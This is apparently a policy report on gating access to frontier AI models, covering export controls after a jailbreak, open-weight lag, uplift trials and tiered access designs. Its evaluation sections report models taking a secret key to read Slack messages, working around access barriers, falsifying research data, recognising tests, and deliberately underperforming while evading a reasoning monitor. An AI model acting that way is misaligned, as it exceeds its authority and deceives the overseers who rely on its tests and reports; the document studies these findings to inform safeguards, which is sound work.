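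Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5. So for four days, selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public couldn't use the safer one. This makes sense if officials trusted named organisations more than Anthropic's filters, but it is odd if they aimed to restrict the more dangerous product.

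The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 initially went only to government-approved American organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

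### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The first letter cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence services could use, but it didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Two days later, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the government's concerns, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026).

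The worry behind this was sensible. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that removed all of them would give the public, and foreign intelligence services, a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic disputed this account of the Amazon technique. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic thought that if the government recalled every model with a jailbreak this narrow, no leading company could release anything new. It accepted that the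 government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a clear legal process based on technical facts.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point, although officials may have had unpublished evidence.

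Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. That measure depends on what other developers have released, so the same jailbreak becomes less serious as downloadable models improve.

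### Is using a model an export?

The legal argument is mainly about whether a foreigner who chats with a model has received an export. The export bureau had long said no for similar services. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

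The government could argue that access to a model eventually gives away the model itself. Through distillation, a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to Harvard Law Review, the argument is weak because the export rules already allow a similar risk with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export.

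Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology. That argument seems more promising, at least when a model gives a foreign user detailed instructions for making a controlled item. But the June letter restricted the models themselves, even for help with poems and spreadsheets.

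One of the provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national. The second provision allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the second provision requires. They also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities.

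On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order a week later, leaving unsettled whether it had the power to impose it.

### Approved customers and voluntary review

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a public fight. On 26 June it announced that, at the administration's request, only about 20 government-approved customers, which it didn't name, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. It also said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The government was therefore limiting access to a model that OpenAI could have released more widely under its own capability thresholds.

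Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, with no law or process behind those decisions.

The government had begun to set up a process. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. Security agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners.

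This is a government capability threshold, but the public can't read it. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so an organisation that wants to become one can't tell whether it needs to show good intentions, technical skill, secure computers or only American ownership. The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what each organisation does. It also wants independent research centres to check the tests, because the same official currently helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

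The administration completed the framework in early August. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Companies are expected to submit a model for government review if they plan to keep it on their own servers, behind filters and monitoring, but they don't have to if they plan to let anyone download it. The exemption may help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but it's backwards as a safety rule, because the case for testing before release is stronger for an open model than for a closed one, which can still be corrected or withdrawn after release.

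The system is voluntary, but Kessler said in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky.

By December 2026 the formal export rules contained fewer provisions on AI models than they had a year earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bureau finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. The same regulation added controls on remote access to chips, but not to models. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or have parents based, in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's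 H100 chips. Foreigners who use an American model through an online service face no general licence requirement, but the government can still send a developer another letter.

### What nationality measures

A person's nationality is no evidence of how carefully they will use a model. The June order would have let a reckless American student keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a careful security engineer in Toronto. Nationality is also weak evidence of whether someone is malicious; Bruce Ivins, the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, was American.

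Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio, introduced above, shows how poorly targeted the rule was. Suppose that 80 per cent of the million users in the invented example are foreign, and that foreigners are no more likely than Americans to be malicious. Barring foreigners stops 80 per cent of the misuse and 80 per cent of the legitimate use, so the ratio is 1, the same as for barring people at random. The ban would prevent 800 units of harm and lose 8,000 units of benefit. Even if all ten malicious users were foreign, the ratio would be only 1.25.

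Nationality is more useful as a sign of rivalry between states. Someone working for Chinese military intelligence is probably a Chinese citizen, and the Chinese government can put more pressure on people and companies in China than on those in Canada. But that is a reason to restrict particular countries. If users from a few rival states made up 5 per cent of the total and did half the harm, barring only them would have a targetedness ratio of 10. This assumes they couldn't evade the ban, which is optimistic because an intelligence service can recruit an American or set up a company in Delaware.

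The November chip rule is better designed in this respect. It applies to companies based on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, and it exempts small amounts of computing power. It doesn't affect a Chinese doctoral student in Boston, whereas the June order would have barred her from Fable 5 unless she was a permanent resident.

The think tank CEPA argues that the blanket ban, which was meant to stop bad actors, also harmed cyber defenders and angered Europeans. The government seems to have recognised part of the problem, since the letter of 26 June explicitly exempted foreign employees of approved organisations. After two weeks, the government had largely replaced a nationality test with an employer test, which is close to the vetting Anthropic already did.

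The user's nationality does not affect whether a model takes unauthorised actions, so Mythos 5 would be just as likely to exceed its instructions for an American as for anyone else.

### When anyone can download the weights

Every gate described so far works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. In June Anthropic could switch off two models worldwide within hours, but a developer can't do that once it has published a model's weights.

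A user who downloads the weights can run the model without outside filters, and nobody else sees the requests. The model may refuse to help with an attack, but the user can remove these refusals with further training. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't delete the copies people already have. Export law generally doesn't cover published software. The largest models need expensive hardware to run, which deters some people, but a criminal can rent it.

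Careless users also lose some protection when a model's weights are public. A company that hosts a model can warn a hobbyist about a dangerous experiment, pause an agent before it deletes the wrong files, or run monitors that catch a model overstepping its task. Someone running a downloaded model has these protections only if he sets them up himself, and the people who most need them are probably the least likely to do so.

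The value of vetting therefore depends on how soon an equally capable open model appears. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). That estimate dates from 16 October, a week before K3.1 Pro's release, so the gap may since have narrowed.

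Anthropic announced Mythos in April. If the gap of six to seven months applied to it, people could download an equally capable hacking model by about November. That is probably too early, because Mythos was ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, and benchmarks can make open models look closer to the leading models than they are in real work. Still, the delay is more likely to be months than many years.

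A developer can make an open model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, but K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

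It isn't surprising that so much of the ability survived, because a model that is very good at writing and debugging programs already knows most of what it needs to find their weaknesses. Moonshot couldn't remove that knowledge without ruining the model for programmers. An attacker who has the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Removing data might work better for biological weapons, where more of the dangerous knowledge is specialised and a novice would have trouble finding good material to put back. Removing data has one clear advantage over vetting, because it applies wherever the model goes and whoever uses it.

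### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should plan for dangerous abilities to spread. The first model with a new ability is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it soon falls, so more developers can afford to. Preventing this spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive control over who may own computers and how they may use them. Toner calls the time between an ability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks society should use it to strengthen its defences.

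On this view, vetted access is useful even though it will eventually fail. For example, the restrictions on Mythos gave Project Glasswing's partners time to look for flaws before attackers had similar models.

But fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it, and a few months may not be enough. Once a fix exists, hospitals and power companies still have to install it, sometimes on equipment they can't easily switch off. Governments are even slower. The new White House rules for screening DNA orders will take about 11 months to come fully into effect, longer than any current estimate of the open-weight lag.

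The plan also works less well for some dangers than for others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop, test and produce even when things go well. If a model made it easy to create a pandemic, a six-month delay would help with stockpiling masks and improving disease surveillance, but it would be reckless to count on solving the problem in that time. The case for persuading developers not to publish the weights at all is stronger for an ability like that, despite the drawbacks Toner describes.

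It also matters which developer reaches a capability first. Defenders get a head start only if the leading developer tells them what its model can do and keeps the model under control. Theft of the weights could end that head start within hours, and distillation could shorten it. If the leading developer published its weights, there might be no head start at all. Controls on chips could help by slowing such developers down, and unlike a ban on foreign users, they take effect before there are any weights to download.

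These are good reasons to want a longer delay, but preparing for its end is still necessary. Better defences also have an advantage over vetting. A hospital that repairs its software is harder for a criminal to break into, and also safer from a careless tester or a model that acts outside its task.

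## Can tests show which kind of danger a model poses?

A company can act on a threshold only if it can tell when a model has crossed it. Each source of harm needs a different measurement. Testers need to know how much the model adds to malicious users' ability to cause harm, how often it makes serious mistakes in legitimate work for good-faith users, and how often per run it takes unauthorised actions. Companies mostly measure what the model can do by itself, because that is much easier, but ability predicts some of these dangers better than others.

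### Novices in a real laboratory

Researchers cannot ethically recruit terrorists, so they measure uplift with honest volunteers and harmless materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and worked four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The rest could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

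The five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the volunteers made only a harmless virus carrying a fluorescent protein. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

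Nine successes are too few to rule out uplift, even though the result suggests none. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

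The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit. It got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models don't provide a tenfold uplift, but it does little to rule out a doubling.

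The trial also tested old models, the newest of which came out in August 2025, more than a year before Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving.

### What a model can do and what people achieve with it

Models of about the same age helped novices much more with biology problems they could solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores available. The study was small, with ten people answering the written questions and 47 doing the programming tasks.

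The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory, where the models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and novices had little chance of noticing the errors. The volunteers rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

Testing a model on its own can greatly overstate how much it helps people who mean well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either an AI model or any other source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer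 ones may be better at asking for missing details.

The gap between a model's tested ability and the uplift it gives people probably depends on how much work is left for the person. A novice growing a virus has to do the lab work himself, whereas someone who asks an agent to break into a server may only have to state the goal. Tests of ability should therefore predict uplift better in hacking than in biology.

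### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking concerns what a model can do without human guidance, so the company mainly tested Astra working without human help. One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, and full credit if the attack can run any code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested.

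OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra could have read about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

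OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, both strengthened against attack. The experts supervised for safety but couldn't offer ideas or steer the research, and Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it turned limited access into higher privileges within 12 hours.

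Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine in these tests, the sandbox that would normally contain the attack was off.

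Both sets of results can be right, because the targets and conditions differed. A successful break-in proves that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that one set-up didn't work, so OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's case is weaker on the number of systems Astra can attack. One route to Critical requires working attacks on many hardened critical systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge that Astra could also attack others, which was reasonable given the likely harm from a mistake.

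### Why peak ability reveals little about mistakes

ExploitBench gives a model five attempts at each flaw and awards full credit if any of them succeeds completely. This scoring makes sense for attackers, who can keep trying and may need only one success. An honest user often asks once and acts on the answer, so her risk depends on how often the model gets it wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8 per cent. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100 per cent, so a test of peak ability would not have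 shown their inconsistency.

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a four-step task without a mistake 89 per cent of the time, but a 20-step task only 54 per cent of the time.

The exam doesn't measure how often models go wrong in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the remaining errors, and a mistake such as miscounting mugs is harmless. To estimate the risk of accidents, a company would need to know how often its model is wrong about something like a drug dose, how often users notice, and what happens when they don't.

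Even a test on relevant tasks can mislead if the company runs it only once. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes tests in which models should have rejected flawed engineering problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of 30 in one run, 26 in another and 29 in a third, so its failure rate ranged from 3 to 23 per cent.

### Trained and untrained users

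If a model is safe only with care, training its users should prevent a good share of the accidents. Researchers could test this by giving the same model to good-faith users, training a random half of them, and counting the serious mistakes in each half. Such trials are hard to find and may not exist.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test. Sixty people ranked options in a survival exercise with an AI assistant's help, before and after training in how to prompt it. People who began with a poor ranking got poorer advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their mistakes. The advice improved after the training, but errors still got through. Everyone received some form of training, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and the exercise involved no real harm.

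The laboratory trial can't answer the question either, because Hong and colleagues gave all 153 volunteers a four-hour lesson in using AI before dividing them into groups. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students worked through cases with or without a model. Those with a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. Members of the public gained nothing from AI in the larger medical study, so medical knowledge may help people use a model well. But the two studies used different cases, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of this.

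A proper trial would have to be large. Suppose untrained users make a serious mistake in one task in 1,000, and training cuts that to one in 10,000. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 tasks in each group to see about ten mistakes among the untrained users and one among the trained. Few universities could afford a trial of that size, but an AI company could offer a short course to a random sample of its customers and compare what happens.

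### Compared with what?

Uplift also depends on the baseline, meaning what people could do without the new model. Suppose 5 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 15 per cent with the best public model and 16 per cent with a new one. The new model more than triples the success rate compared with the internet alone, but adds one percentage point to the best public model's rate.

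Companies don't all use the same baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares several companies' hacking thresholds and finds many only weakly connected to evidence. Amazon's hacking threshold counted only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so it became harder to reach as public models improved. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

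A moving baseline can hide a large change. Ten releases that each add one percentage point would take the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent, though no single release would look important. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it will eventually flag every good new model, including those that add nothing to what people can already download. The fixed baseline is better for deciding how much protection society needs, and the moving one for deciding whether withholding a particular model would help.

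Tests of the risk to good-faith users should compare using the model with what those users would have done otherwise. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in 5 per cent of cases may still prevent harm if its users would have made worse decisions without it.

### Counting rare failures

Unauthorised model actions are easier to count than accidents, because testers can run a model thousands of times without recruiting anyone. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in about one task in 1,600. In one case, where a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, with no sign that the user had permitted this.

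The table compares this with other simulated tests in the system card. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether Astra would falsify data in a research task.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 (0.06%) | 73 of 54,218 (0.13%) |
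| Unintended outcomes in office tasks, without a policy on when to ask for approval | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 19% | 64% |
| Hacking exercise whose rules didn't mention the internet | 60 of 499 (12%) | Not reported |
| Same exercise, with internet access more explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | Not reported |
| Falsifying data in a research task | 17 of 10,000 (0.17%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
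| Same task, with the harm of false data explained | 0 of 20,000 | Not reported |

Astra did better wherever the card gives both figures, but its rate of unauthorised actions varied with the test conditions. In the hacking exercise, clearer rules cut the rate thirtyfold. A company that tested only with the clearer rules would have greatly underestimated the rate for customers who write vague ones.

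Rare failures take many trials to rule out. If a model fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance that it gets through 3,000 trials without failing is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. So testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If they see one failure, they need about 4,750 trials in total to make the same claim.

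The number of clean trials needed is about three divided by the rate testers want to rule out. After Apollo's 20,000 clean runs, Astra's rate on that task is probably below one in 6,700. In the invented example above, a million users each start 100 runs a year, so a rate just under one in 1,000 could still mean nearly 100,000 unauthorised actions a year.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one task 3,000 times shows how reliably the model does that task, but it shows little about the other tasks customers will give it. The same numbers apply to accidents, but each trial needs a person as well as a model.

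### Models that recognise tests

A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety if the model detects that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Partly because of these mentions, and partly because it had little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

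In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests the improvement is real, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also deliberately do badly to look harmless. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But a low score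 from Astra is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from Sol.

### When a company can't rule out a capability

Because low scores prove so little, companies sometimes apply stronger protections before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra in biology. It gave the model four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a pass mark based on experts' scores. Astra passed three, but one of those passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra initially scored 63 per cent on that 60-question test, below the pass mark of 80, but it had refused to answer many of the questions, and counting those refusals as correct raised its score to 90 per cent. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and said that further laboratory trials might change that conclusion.

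This caution makes sense when a single mistake could start an epidemic. But whether a company can rule out a danger depends on its tests as well as on the model. OpenAI thinks that two of the four tests may now be too easy to show differences between strong models. If every new model passes, the company has to assume that all of them are dangerous, even those that would not help a novice in a real laboratory. Trials with real people could correct this, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues started theirs in June 2025 and published it in February 2026, after companies had released newer models.

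Companies don't take the same approach to careless users. They let the public use most current models, although nobody has ruled out that an untrained person could accidentally cause a disaster with one. This is partly justified because so many people use AI that somebody would have noticed by now if ordinary mistakes often led to catastrophe. That experience is much less reassuring about new abilities, or about models with reduced safeguards that only a few thousand people have used.

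## Three ways to build the distinction into thresholds

A company could change its thresholds to show whether a model is dangerous when used carelessly, when used maliciously or when it acts without being asked. The three designs here are invented for comparison, and no company or government uses any of them in exactly this form.

In the *one level per model* design, the company assigns each model a level on Crawford's scale. Each level has its own access rule, ranging from a ban at level 1 to no restrictions at level 4. If a model has several uses, the most dangerous one determines its level, because anyone given access for one use can try the others.

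With *labelled thresholds*, the company keeps its capability thresholds and attaches a record to each. The record has an entry for careless users, one for malicious users and one for the model itself, each marked "minor", "serious" or "not ruled out". If an entry is "serious" or "not ruled out", the company must apply the matching remedy: training or a competence test for carelessness, vetting for malice, and containment and monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model. The remedies apply only to the ability that the threshold describes, so they don't affect people who never use that ability.

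The *safeguards only* option leaves the thresholds as they are. When a model crosses one, staff ask who or what would cause the harm and choose protections to match, but the policy doesn't record the answer. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra, when one finding about hacking led to separate protections against criminals and against the model itself.

### Three models in each design

The first case is a general coding agent that can delete its users' files and databases but is only moderately good at hacking. The second is a model that finds flaws in software and writes working attacks. The third is a biological design model, which proposes new proteins or genetic sequences. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that a tool that guides vaccine development by predicting how easily a virus spreads could also help someone design a worse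 virus.

| Model | One level per model | Labelled thresholds | Safeguards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Trained programmers (level 2) or almost anyone (level 3), depending on how bad a lost database is | Anyone, with no required conditions, because it crosses no threshold | Anyone, with whatever protections the company adds |
| Flaw-finding model | Almost anyone (level 3) if judged by good-faith use; trained professionals (level 2) if judged by the worst attack | Vetted and competent security teams, in isolated environments | Probably the same teams, on conditions the company chooses |
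| Biological design model | Trained biologists (level 2) | Vetted and competent biologists, for the risky functions only | Vetted biologists, if the developer has a relevant threshold |

A single level doesn't describe the coding agent's risks well. A beginner could wipe out a firm's customer records by approving a command he doesn't understand, which suggests level 2. But then only trained programmers could use the agent, even though a nightly backup would make most of the damage reversible. Under level 3, the beginner could use it, but nobody would be told to make the backup. Neither level indicates that the agent might delete files nobody asked it to touch, which can happen even when an expert is using it.

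The other two designs don't cover this agent, because it is far from causing the thousands of deaths that current thresholds address. Labelled thresholds would at least make the gap visible, because companies filling in the records for their present thresholds would have little to write under careless users. Readers could then ask whether a lower threshold was missing. A company might add one for agents that can make irreversible changes to a user's systems, and require backups and a confirmation before each deletion.

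The flaw-finding model gets two different levels, and both lead to mistakes. At Level 3, criminals would get access. At Level 2, a criminal with a testing certificate would get access, but a self-taught volunteer who maintains a widely used program would not. With labelled thresholds, the entry for malicious users would be "serious", and so would the entry for the model itself, given how often Mythos 5 overstepped in the British tests. Carelessness would be "not ruled out", because of amateurs like the shop owner whose website is on a shared server. She could still get a list of her site's flaws from a scanning service, since that doesn't require the restricted ability to attack.

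A conscientious company would probably end up with much the same arrangement with safeguards only, but a hurried one could vet its customers and skip the containment, and an outsider comparing its policy with its conduct would find no violation.

All three designs have problems in biology. Level 2 treats training as proof of good character, and the anthrax case is evidence against that. It also covers the whole model, so a chemist designing an enzyme for washing powder would need the same clearance as a virologist. The safeguards-only design may not help, because many biological tools come from university laboratories that have no frontier safety framework.

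Labelled thresholds suffer from a lack of evidence. For a model that designs biological sequences, malice is clearly a serious danger. The model itself is a minor danger if it only returns sequences, but a greater one if an agent can send them to an automated laboratory. The danger from carelessness is the hardest to assess. A design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it, and at that point the laboratory's safety rules apply. But *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) notes that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do, so a careful biologist could build something more dangerous than she intended.

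The entry for carelessness should therefore be "not ruled out". If most entries for most models were the same, most models would need most of the remedies, and the labels would no longer distinguish between them. The design depends on tests of careless use that hardly anyone has run.

### Published proposals for tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) is the closest published proposal to giving each model one level. Tier 1, "AI for Learning", covers deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously or download. Tier 2, "AI for Exploration", is for research and development, with identity checks and usage records that tighten as models become more capable. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, and developers would not publish their weights.

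They score a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and its safety record. Each score points to a tier, and the highest one wins:

Tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, consequence tier, usage and safety tier)

The coding agent might score 2 for capability, consequences and usage. But if it works for long periods with authority over outside systems, it reaches the fourth of five steps on the autonomy scale, which pushes it towards Tier 3. If its autonomy score is 3, its highest score is 3, and a freelance programmer could no longer use it. A good safety record wouldn't move the agent to a lower tier, because it only loosens the conditions within a tier. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra would presumably both be in Tier 3, although Astra oversteps far less.

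Toh and Jain treat misuse and malfunction together, so a system's tier doesn't show which one to guard against. A strength of their scheme is that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would run it, whereas developers currently classify their own models. They also accept that weights will leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that restricting the best models concentrates power.

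Proposals for a single field tend to consider the user as well as the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that developers of models with hacking skills promote access, manage it or deny it by default, depending partly on how securely the defending organisation can use the model and how much other people depend on that organisation. The first of these factors concerns care, which a check for malice would miss. Under the strictest of the paper's example schemes, a government or other operator keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences. A hospital with no security experts could then benefit from the model without having to show that it could handle it.

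For biology, Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels and would fully publish only tools at the lowest. At the other levels, users must show that they are legitimate. A developer that hosts a tool can apply the lighter checks of a lower level, because it can monitor use and keep its guardrails in place. The same tool can therefore be open to more people through an online service than as a download. The levels are still unsettled. A month after the framework appeared, Yassif, their colleague at NTI, wrote that the organisation would next establish clearly defined risk tiers. Feldman and colleagues propose three tiers of customer checks, modelled on the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow.

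### Should the distinction decide who gets access?

The best reason to tie access to the source of harm is that the company then has to match the remedy to the danger. Staff can make that match without labels, as OpenAI largely did with Astra. But labels written in advance help when a company is in a hurry or an outsider wants to check its work.

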